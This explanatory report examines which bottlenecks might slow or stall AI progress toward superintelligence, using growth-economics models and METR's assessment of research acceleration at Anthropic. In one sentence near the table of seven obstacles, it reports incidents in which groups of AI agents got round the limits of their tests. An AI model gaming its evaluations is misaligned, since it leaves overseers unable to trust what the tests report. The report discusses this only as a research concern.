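# Which obstacle will slow or stop AI first on the way to superintelligence?

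## What is being asked, and which obstacles are in question?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical kind of artificial intelligence that would outperform large organisations of people at nearly every intellectual task. People who expect it mostly reason from the past decade, in which developers used more computing power on their models every year, learned to get more out of it, and saw the models improve. In June 2026, fourteen researchers at Google DeepMind released *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which they were still revising in November. They go through the obstacles that might interrupt this pattern between human-level AI and superintelligence, and ask whether each would hold AI at a plateau for a number of years or only slow its progress.

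They leave the question open. They think AI is unlikely to stop at or near human ability, at least if one counts what many AI systems can do together, but they allow that the current way of building AI may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade. A slowdown would delay superintelligence by an amount one can estimate from the new rate of progress, whereas a plateau would last until somebody removed its cause, and trend lines can't predict when that would happen.

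### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI about as able as a person across most cognitive tasks. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold at the median human, and they expect the first AGI to far exceed it on many tasks, since current models already do. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) means AI more capable than large organisations of people across a very broad range of tasks. AlphaGo, which surpassed the best human Go players, does not qualify because it excels only at Go.

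*From AGI to ASI* sets a high bar for superintelligence. A superintelligence would reliably do better than tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner. The paper limits the experts' time and technology because people with unlimited time and modern tools could in principle match any superintelligence by first building one. Under the paper's definitions, a system at the level of a human expert in every field would fall between AGI and ASI, although many people would already call it superintelligent.

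A friction, or bottleneck, is anything that makes further AI progress slower or more expensive than the recent trend. In a slowdown, general capability keeps improving, but more slowly than before. In a plateau, it makes no material gain for several years. A friction that causes a plateau is a blocker. The binding friction is the one that sets the pace at a given time, so easing any other would change little. For example, if a company has more good ideas than chips to test them on, chips are binding, and hiring more researchers will not help much.

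Not everyone who plans for the future of AI distinguishes a stall from a slowdown. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written for the OECD, does so in two of its four scenarios, "Progress Stalls" and "Progress Slows". The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups its five scenarios into three technological trajectories, in which progress by 2030 has slowed, continued or taken off, with no separate trajectory for a stall. That may be reasonable for a government planning four years ahead, but over the longer period from AGI to superintelligence it hides the most important difference, which is whether progress stops or only slows.

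### How developers make current models

Most of the obstacles affect a particular step in building a model. Developers first train a large neural network, almost always a type called a transformer, to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of human writing. This step, called pretraining, gives the network most of its general knowledge. The later stages of training increasingly rely on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. Genewein and colleagues report that over the last year these later stages have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, and even more.

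After training, the network's internal settings stay frozen, but the finished model can still do better if it computes for longer before it answers. For instance, it can write out a chain of reasoning, or produce several answers and choose among them. Researchers call this test-time or inference-time scaling. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a multinational expert assessment, found that developers had widely adopted the practice. According to Genewein and colleagues, however, the benefit of additional thinking time levels off fairly quickly with today's models.

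### Effective compute

Effective compute is the amount of computing power ("compute") a developer has, multiplied by how efficiently its algorithms use that power. A training method that reaches the same performance with a third of the computation therefore raises effective compute as much as tripling the number of machines would.

Three factors drive its growth. Genewein and colleagues put the gain in computation per dollar at about 1.5 times a year, a rate that has held for six decades. Investment in hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the last decade. Better algorithms have cut the computation needed for a given level of performance about threefold a year. Multiplied together,

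1.5 × 2.5 × 3 = 11.25,

which the DeepMind researchers round down to 10 as a cautious figure. The first two factors alone give 3.75, and that agrees well with the roughly fourfold yearly growth in the computation behind the largest training runs.

The three numbers are not equally reliable. The hardware factor has the longest record and probably the least uncertainty. Investment is easier to count than to predict, because it depends on choices that a few companies can reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points to announced data-centre investments of hundreds of billions of dollars as a sign of commitment, but the announced data centres may not all be built.

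The algorithm factor is the least certain. An earlier edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), gave a tenfold gain in training efficiency every two to five years across image recognition, game-playing and language, or 1.6 to 3.2 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates a higher rate, which the DeepMind researchers cite as about sixfold. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. It presents an economic model of whether AI could keep accelerating its own development with no additional chips or people. In that model, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would alone resolve 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than all the other inputs combined.

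Small differences in a yearly growth factor compound quickly. With hardware and investment held at their central values, effective compute grows about 6 times a year if the algorithm factor is 1.6, and about 22 times a year if it is 6. After three years, effective compute has grown about 200-fold in the first case and more than 11,000-fold in the second. A forecast that gives "ten times a year" without a range leaves out this uncertainty.

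The same arithmetic shows how an obstacle can slow progress without stopping it. If investment stayed level, improvements in hardware and algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 4.5 a year, which is a slowdown but far from a plateau. The weak assumption is that algorithms would keep improving at the old rate when researchers no longer had ever more machines to test them on. Whether an obstacle blocks progress or only slows it often depends on how well one input can substitute for another.

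Effective compute also doesn't translate into ability at any known rate. Capability may rise only linearly as effective compute grows exponentially, or it may rise in proportion to effective compute, and Genewein and colleagues say that nobody can give a definitive answer. They also consider a case in which the best single model stops improving on the day it reaches human level, when developers can afford to run only 1,000 copies. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year, five years later they could run 100 million copies, or a million copies at a hundred times the speed. It would be strange to call that a plateau if the copies, working together, could do things that the original thousand could not, so general capability has to include what groups of models achieve.

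### Two yardsticks

A claim that progress has slowed needs a measure of progress, and two recur in the evidence. The first is the capability index. A single benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test problems, is of little use over a long period: early models all score near zero on it, and a few years or even months later the leading models all score near the top. Ho and colleagues stitched many benchmarks together. They assumed that each model *m* has one capability, *C*, and that each benchmark *b* has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *a*, and that the model's score follows

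score = S(*a* × (*C* − *D*)),

where S is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. They then looked for the values that best fit 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Because the benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, two models that never took the same test can still get a place on one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version, with rescaled numbers, as the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI.

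Ho and colleagues acknowledge that putting ability into one number is a simplification. Anthropic's Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted and worse on a benchmark that involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. The index also scores models one at a time, so it could miss a gain that came purely from running more copies together, which matters for the question of plateaus.

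The second yardstick is the time horizon, developed by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long a skilled human would need. A model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. According to Tadepalli's summary, the time horizon of the leading models on METR's software and research tasks has doubled every four to seven months. Time horizons are easier to grasp than index points, but they cover a narrower range of work.

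The two measures have moved together so far. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. On their fitted line, a one-unit increase in capability, slightly less than the distance from GPT-4 to GPT-5, corresponds to tasks about forty times as long. This pattern comes from past models, so it does not guarantee that the two measures will match during a future slowdown.

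### Four routes and seven obstacles

Genewein and colleagues see four ways from AGI to superintelligence. The first is scaling, in which developers keep increasing model size, data and compute, though it is uncertain how much ability each increase will add. The second is a paradigm shift, which would replace the core of the present method with a different architecture or learning procedure and is nearly impossible to forecast. Superintelligence might also come from groups of agents, if many human-level systems divided work as a company or a market does and together surpassed any human organisation. The last route is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, a loop that could accelerate sharply or peter out early.

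Progress can happen on all four routes at once, and gains on one can help the others. Only scaling has a historical record from which to forecast. An obstacle may also block one route but not the others. The cost of hardware, for example, limits scaling much more than it limits a paradigm shift that makes better use of existing hardware.

The table lists the seven bottlenecks, with the main counter-force that the DeepMind researchers name for each and the way they lean.

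| Bottleneck | How it would slow AI | Counter-force | Their leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The data wall | Models need more good training data than people produce | Synthetic data: simulations, and records of AI acting in real or simulated settings | A friction and no fundamental blocker, if data generation keeps pace with compute |
| Economics of AI progress | Chips, energy and data centres cost more than AI earns; moving data between chips wastes computing power | Income from AI; algorithms that need less hardware; new chip and network designs | Marginal if ideas drive progress, major if scaling alone does |
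| Pretraining runs out of steam | Faults such as invented facts or the inability to keep learning persist however large the model | Additions to the method: reinforcement learning, tools, retrieval of documents, longer thinking | Perhaps only a friction, though some faults may turn out to be blockers |
| Research gets harder | Each new advance takes more effort than the last | AI researchers, which developers can copy in large numbers | Perhaps a minor friction |
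| The abstraction barrier | AI trained on human concepts cannot form new ones | Groups of agents; learning directly from sensors and experiments | Open; it could hold a single system near human level |
| The evaluation problem | People cannot grade superhuman work, and AI learns to exploit flaws in automatic tests | Automatically generated tests; open-ended goals such as scientific progress | A serious possibility |
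| Deliberate slowdown | Regulation, restraint by companies, or public backlash after accidents | Economic and military competition between countries | Plausible; coordination between countries is difficult |

The leanings are judgements, and the DeepMind researchers treat the true weight of every row as an open research question. Their discussion of evaluation draws on incidents from the summer of 2026 in which large groups of AI agents got round the limits of their tests, so at least that passage was written after the first version.

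The rows are not independent. Simulated data, automated researchers and groups of agents all consume compute, so a shortage of chips or money would slow progress directly and also weaken the remedies for the data wall, harder research and the abstraction barrier. The rows on pretraining and abstraction cover versions of the same worry, that the present method lacks an idea that more resources cannot supply.

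The time that experiments take is a further obstacle, though it has no row of its own. Genewein and colleagues discuss it under recursive self-improvement. A digital researcher may think many times faster than a human, but it still has to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results, and a factory cannot produce better chips as fast as the researcher can think.

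## When does a scarce input stop progress, and when does it only slow it?

Suppose a company could run a million automated researchers tomorrow but had no more chips for their experiments than it has today. Its research would speed up by an amount that depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. If careful design lets a researcher learn from one experiment what used to take ten, the fixed supply of chips matters little. If every idea needs its own large test, most of the researchers will spend their time waiting for chips. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of problem.

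### How well one input can replace another

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply the formula to AI companies. Let L be research labour, human or automated, and C the computing power available for experiments. Together they produce an amount of research effort per month, R:

R = [α × C^ρ + (1 − α) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much compute counts relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a company can swap one for the other. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a company that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of chips to researchers by about σ%. At σ = 0 it can't change the ratio, because the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. At high values of σ it can do almost everything with whichever input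 is cheaper. The formula is called "constant elasticity of substitution" because it assumes that σ stays the same however much of each input the company uses.

Choose units so that C and L both equal 1 today, which makes R equal 1 as well. Now hold C fixed and let L grow. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L rises. The labour term disappears, which leaves

R → (α × C^ρ)^(1/ρ) = α^(1/ρ) × C.

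With C = 1, research effort can therefore never exceed α^(1/ρ) times today's level, however many researchers the company adds. If α is 0.5 and σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the ceiling is 2. When σ = 1, the formula becomes C^α × L^(1−α), and research effort has no ceiling at that or any higher value of σ. The table gives research effort, as a multiple of today's, for α = 0.5.

| σ | 10 times the researchers | 100 times | 1 million times | Ceiling |
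|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 14 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | none |

Small differences in σ have a large effect on the right of the table but very little on the left. With ten times the researchers, a company with a σ of 0.8 would gain almost as much as one with no ceiling. We may therefore learn little about how high the ceiling is from the first years of automated research. The ceiling can also be too far away to matter. At σ = 0.9, a million times the researchers would still leave the company at less than a fifth of its limit.

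The weight α matters nearly as much. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, derive the same expression for a whole economy and state it in terms of cost shares, which are easier to observe. In their version, α is the share of spending on the input that stays fixed. For research, that would be the share of a company's research budget now spent on experimental compute. At σ = 0.8, the ceiling is 625 for a company that spends 20% of its research budget on compute and 2.4 for one that spends 80%.

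### A limit on speed

All of these numbers cap the speed of research, not how capable AI can eventually become. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, the ceiling is the maximum speed of software progress as the supply of automated thinking grows without limit on fixed hardware. A company that reached a ceiling of 2 would still do research twice as fast as today for as long as it kept its chips. So a substitution ceiling by itself prevents or slows an acceleration, but doesn't cause a plateau.

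The ceiling also moves, since it is a multiple of C. If experimental compute quadruples, so does the ceiling.

It is less obvious what "fixed compute" means. A fixed number of chips may support more and more research if better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and in that case C grows as the software improves. But researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the largest ones. Whitfill and Wu build a second version of their model for this case, in which the scarce input is the number of near-frontier experiments, which is proportional to research compute divided by the compute used to train the leading model. Better algorithms don't raise this number, because they make both amounts of compute more effective by the same proportion. If the leading models grow while research compute doesn't, the company can run fewer such experiments each year. The choice between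 the two versions matters a great deal, because Whitfill and Wu's estimates of σ from them fall on opposite sides of 1.

### Diminishing returns

Research effort also has to turn into progress, and in most fields the same effort yields less as the easy discoveries run out. Let A be software efficiency, the amount of useful work that developers get from a unit of computing power. Tadepalli uses a standard equation from growth economics, and applied to A it gives the growth rate g as

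g = δ × R^λ × A^(−β).

Here δ is a constant that fixes the units. The exponent λ, between 0 and 1, allows for duplicated work. At λ = 0.5, a company needs four times the effort to double its rate of progress. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At β = 1, the growth rate halves every time efficiency doubles, if effort stays the same.

The returns to research effort, r = λ/β, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows r times as fast. For most of AI's history, the effort came from people, and progress continued because companies hired more of them and gave them more machines.

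Now let AI do the research on a fixed stock of hardware, and leave aside for the moment any ceiling from scarce experiments. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for R makes the growth rate proportional to

A^(λ − β).

If r is above 1, λ exceeds β, and the growth rate rises as efficiency improves. Each improvement speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of finding the next one slows it down, and in the equation A becomes infinite after a finite time. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If r is below 1, the growth rate falls steadily but never reaches zero. Some published estimates of r are above 1 and others are below it.

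Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. If λ = 0.5 and β = 1, then r is 0.5 and each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 6 months, the fifth takes 24 months and the tenth about 11 years. The next table compares this case with three others in which the first doubling also takes 6 months.

| Who does the research | λ | β | r | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling |
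|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI on fixed hardware | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 3 months | 5 to 6 weeks |
| AI on fixed hardware | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 10 months | 21 months |
| AI on fixed hardware | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 24 months | 11 years |
| Research effort that never grows | any | 1 | – | 8 years | 256 years |

An 11-year doubling time is growth of about 6% a year. Anybody waiting for the next large improvement would call that a plateau, even though growth in the equation keeps slowing without ever stopping. The plateau would be at a high level, because software would by then be 512 times as efficient as at the start, but the equation doesn't show how much more capable that would make AI.

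The two middle rows have the same r but very different outcomes. An r below 1 means that AI can't keep accelerating its own progress with fixed hardware, but how abruptly progress slows depends on β − λ, the gap between the two exponents. So r is the number that matters for whether AI will improve itself explosively, while the risk of a plateau depends on both r and β − λ.

### Why the two effects are worse together

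A ceiling on research effort can nearly halt progress if ideas get harder to find, but does little harm otherwise. Suppose a company's software currently doubles in efficiency in 6 months, with λ = 0.5, β = 1 and a ceiling of 16 times its current research effort. If the company immediately adds enough automated researchers to reach the ceiling, its growth rate rises by a factor of 16^0.5, or fourfold, and the next doubling takes about 6 weeks. Effort can't rise any further, so each later doubling takes twice as long as the one before, with the fifth taking two years and the tenth 64 years.

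Whitfill and Wu prove a stricter version of this point. With σ below 1 and fixed research compute, progress can accelerate without end only if β is negative, meaning each discovery makes the next easier. They find that fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

Automated researchers might not face the same β as people. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, consider two reasons why innovation gets harder. One is that people have to learn more and more before they reach the edge of a field, a burden that an AI might escape if it can absorb far more of what is known. The other is that researchers use up the easy discoveries, which the paper compares to fishing in a pond where AI may improve the fishermen but doesn't add fish. On this view, automation might lower β without removing it,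 and I don't see how anyone could know by how much before it happens.

### Four ways to get a true plateau

Neither equation contains a point at which progress stops. For that, at least one of four further conditions has to hold.

The method may have a ceiling on the capability it can reach. Progress then follows an S-shaped curve, fast in the middle and flat at the top, and more researchers or chips only make it flatten sooner. Carnot's theorem, for example, caps the share of heat that any power plant can turn into work, however well it is designed. Genewein and colleagues note that growth in finite systems usually slows this way long before it becomes explosive, but that nobody knows at what point this would happen in AI research. A ceiling on capability is much more serious than a ceiling on speed, though a different method may have a higher one.

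If an essential input (one that nothing else can fully replace, because σ is below 1) stopped growing, it could stop progress. Progress would only slow if the input kept growing slowly, or if it were fixed but researchers kept learning to use it more efficiently. Jones and Tonetti work through an economy in which machines become infinitely productive at 95% of tasks while people must always do the other 5%. At σ = 0.5, output rises 20-fold and then grows only as fast as people get better at their remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5% a year, a figure they chose by introspection, which means output takes about 140 years to double.

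Progress may also depend on an idea that nobody has had yet. More money and chips allow more attempts to find it, but they can't guarantee when it will be found. Suppose the chance of finding it is 10% in any year. The average wait is then ten years, with a 35% chance of a longer one. After ten years without success, the average remaining wait is still ten years.

The last condition is an enforced prohibition. It can stop progress even when no input is scarce, and it can start or end suddenly. To cause a plateau, it has to cover every developer able to continue and every way they could do so. For instance, a limit on the size of training runs would still let companies improve their algorithms.

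The essential input is the only one of the four that appears in the equations, as a C or L that stays constant. It is therefore the easiest to forecast, which may also get it more attention than it deserves.

### Why removing one bottleneck exposes the next

Suppose the supply of chips would let training runs grow threefold a year, the supply of electricity fourfold, and the available money tenfold. Training runs would grow threefold a year. If manufacturers then increased the chip supply twentyfold a year, training runs would still grow only fourfold, because electricity would then be the limit. Economists call such scarce inputs "weak links". This example is the extreme case of σ = 0, but scarce inputs also hold back growth, less sharply, at any σ below 1.

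Aghion and colleagues use the idea to explain why computers haven't made the whole economy grow as fast as computing has. Calculation became more than 100 billion times faster between a British codebreaking machine of 1943 and the leading supercomputer of 2016, but economic growth did not accelerate. As some tasks become nearly free, they account for less and less of total cost, while the things people still need and can't easily improve remain expensive.

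Perfecting a single link would raise output surprisingly little. Software accounts for about 2% of the American economy. According to Jones and Tonetti's formula, making it infinitely productive would raise total output by about 2% at σ = 0.5. Doing the same for a third of the economy, their rough estimate for all the thinking work that AI might take over, would raise output by half.

AI research has weak links of its own. In Tadepalli's model it consists of many tasks, some of which only people can do. If h is the share of tasks left to people, then even unlimited automated labour can't raise research above

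h^(−1/(1 − σ))

times what the same people could do alone. At σ = 0.5, automating half of the tasks gives a ceiling of 4. Automating 90% raises it to 100, and automating 99% raises it to 10,000. People can concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the last few to be automated matter far more than the first. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives a homely example of what might be left: a computer inverts a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

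However, reaching that ceiling takes a large supply of automated labour. If AI learns to do more tasks but becomes no more efficient, a company has to spread the same chips over more work, and research soon stops speeding up. If AI becomes more efficient but learns no new tasks, the tasks still done by humans limit progress. Tadepalli finds that the slower of the two improvements sets the long-run pace. A company could therefore solve its most visible problem, say by automating all its programming, and gain much less than it expected.

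Jones and Tonetti calculate that at least 87% of productivity growth from 1950 to 2023 would have disappeared if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, even with the machines they already used improving at the actual rate. The tasks that had not been automated soon limited the gains from better machines, and growth continued because businesses kept automating more of those tasks.

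The exact figure of 87% is uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call their results preliminary, and they estimated how many tasks businesses had automated each year by asking ChatGPT, a method they describe as heroic. The calculation depends on how much faster machines improved than workers did at the same tasks. Their main estimate is at least 3.6 percentage points a year, but that lower bound falls to 0.1 if the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported. A large error here might invalidate the 87% figure, but the weak-link argument would still hold because it rests on σ being below 1, for which there is other evidence.

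It's also unclear how well lessons from a whole economy carry over to an AI company. Jones and Tonetti's examples of tasks that people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. An AI company doesn't need either of these to improve its software, and it already does most of its own tasks on computers. It could plausibly automate nearly all of them while people still did many tasks in the wider economy. But it would still depend on the wider economy for the factories, power stations and building sites that supply its computing power.

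## Is any obstacle holding back progress now?

In this report, an obstacle is holding AI back only if progress has fallen below its recent trend. A shortage alone doesn't count, since AI companies are always short of some input. At the one company that has let outsiders look closely at its research, progress seems to have sped up.

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026 in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. It also saw no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in this conclusion. Progress looks much steadier in measures of public models and everyday research work.

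### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR takes no payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but AI companies give it free use of their models.

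Anthropic shared benchmark scores for its internal models, records of how efficiently it trained them, figures for training compute and headcount, and staff surveys. The team also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

The internal scores matter because a company's best models may not be public. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026. Public releases alone therefore leave out the latest part of the trend.

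In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted material, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

### The acceleration and its cause

The main evidence left in the public version is AECI, Anthropic's own variant of the capability index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

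After also weighing the hidden evidence, most of the METR staff on the project estimated that progress on well-specified tasks had accelerated by a factor of about 2 compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3, and they still disagree. METR had reason to expect less acceleration, because research usually yields diminishing returns and AI progress has relied heavily on growing compute. A marked acceleration would therefore probably need a remarkable increase in some other input.

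METR is confident that the extra speed did not come from faster growth in training compute. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). If both this figure and the doubling are right, then without the additional AI help Anthropic would be improving its models only about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025.

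Staff told METR that AI mostly assists them and rarely contributes on its own. One researcher described finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". Discussing the study on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Luisa Rodriguez said the acceleration began around the time Claude became able to write code for hours without help. The timing fits METR's explanation, but it would also fit any other change Anthropic made that autumn.

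METR considered whether algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments, or data could be bottlenecks. It saw no evidence that limits on any of them would prevent further progress within 12 months. However, its view of the individual bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis. The finding most relevant to a plateau is therefore among the hardest to check. It also covers only a short period and leaves out several of the seven obstacles, such as a missing idea or a deliberate slowdown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for a slowdown while the study was under way.

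### How far to trust the estimate

Estimates of the acceleration vary a good deal with the method. The table includes two from Anthropic's system cards, the technical reports it publishes with its models, and one from the philosopher Toby Ord.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models added | 1.9 |
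| METR, under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord, allowing for a one-off jump | 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | about 2 |

According to Rodriguez, Ord objects that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than earlier Claude models. A bigger run usually brings a one-time jump in ability, and a straight line drawn through that jump looks like faster growth. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an earlier analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raised the same possibility and suggested that later models might return to a slower pace.

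The size of the jump makes this plausible. Anthropic estimates that Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the trend of its earlier models, which had been rising by 13.6 points a year. That is about five months of progress at the old rate, and a jump of that size within a single year would explain most of the difference between Ord's figure and METR's 1.9. Claude Opus 4.7, released later, was only about one point above the old trend.

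There are two good replies. Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump could explain the public models, but argues that it can't explain the newer internal ones. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris points out that the benchmark scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic didn't redact. METR has said that the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously, but outsiders can't tell how much weight that evidence deserves. Even on Ord's reading, Anthropic is moving 40% faster than before.

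A slow start would also exaggerate the acceleration. METR lists reasons to think that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. If so, the company may have been partly catching up with its competitors, which would explain why the figure falls to 1.4 when other developers' models are included. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did. Karthik Tadepalli, whose model of self-accelerating research appeared earlier, tried to test the result with public data. He expected to cast doubt on it but, according to Rodriguez, was convinced.

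The index mostly covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as coding problems with a correct solution. Progress on vaguer work may have sped up less. But METR also found cases where the index understated real improvements. For example, scores in mathematics have hardly accelerated, even as AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

Across the industry, effective compute has grown about 12-fold a year, with computing power contributing about fourfold growth and better algorithms and data contributing the remaining factor of three. If scores rise by a fixed amount each time effective compute doubles, then doubling the pace of improvement would require effective compute to grow 144-fold (12 × 12) a year. If computing power kept growing fourfold, algorithms and data would have to contribute a factor of 36. By the same rough calculation, they would have to contribute only a factor of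 about eight to make the pace 1.4 times as fast.

Anthropic's growth rates may differ from these averages, but 36-fold is still surprisingly high. Either its software has improved extraordinarily fast, or the scores have risen for reasons that effective compute doesn't capture, perhaps because Anthropic now trains its models on tasks closer to those in the benchmarks. This is a reason to take the lower estimates seriously.

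### What the staff say, and what Anthropic says

Employees report much larger gains. In informal polls in October, those who used the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because a gain for an individual is not the same as a gain for the company. A survey that METR (2026) published in May gives another reason for caution. METR's own staff reported smaller benefits from AI than any other group, possibly because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them.

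Counts of code are more objective but not much easier to interpret. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers each added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher whose colleagues don't all agree with him, calculates that this increase alone implies that Anthropic's researchers became more than twice as productive, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Anthropic warns in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain. Even if every researcher became twice as productive, overlapping work or having to share chips would keep the pace of progress from doubling.

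Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied to the study on the day it appeared. In a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the research. He defends the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also promises that Anthropic will publish its own analysis "in the coming weeks", including where the company stands in relation to its safety policy.

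That policy sets a threshold of two years of progress in one year. In August, Anthropic estimated its acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private data, just under the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said, in the filing for its stock-market listing, that it has crossed the threshold. The company has a commercial interest in appearing to move fast, although this admission also commits it to costly security measures.

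### The steadier measures

Epoch AI's public index shows no comparable change in 2026. In Epoch's data to 1 September, the best score of any public model had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's score rose from 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. That difference of two points a year, based on only two models, is too small to count as an acceleration.

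Progress on public models sped up earlier. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether straight or accelerating trends better predicted scores that Epoch had left out when fitting them. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch dates the change in its index to about April 2024. METR's comparison period begins in March 2024, so the acceleration at Anthropic would be in addition to this earlier one.

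OpenAI's internal data on research tasks look even less dramatic. From January to July 2026, its models reached an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, sees no upward trend in the data. OpenAI drew the tasks from real research, so they may be a better guide to ordinary laboratory work than a benchmark with clear-cut answers.

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's research and development Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and people supervised all of this work. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact percentages may be inaccurate, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain such a large increase.

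### Why the measures can disagree

METR and Epoch disagree partly because their data cover different models and dates. METR's figure includes models that Anthropic had not released, and two of the three newest finished training around or after the date of Epoch's data. Epoch follows the best public model from any company, so a company that is behind can improve quickly without changing the record. If Anthropic keeps up its new pace and releases these models, Epoch's index should start to rise faster. If the index stays on its old trend well into 2027, that would be evidence against METR's estimate, or at least against the idea that the whole industry has accelerated.

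Industry totals can also mislead in the other direction. Benjamin Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Growth in the total sped up largely because Anthropic, which had been growing tenfold a year, made up more and more of it, while OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year.

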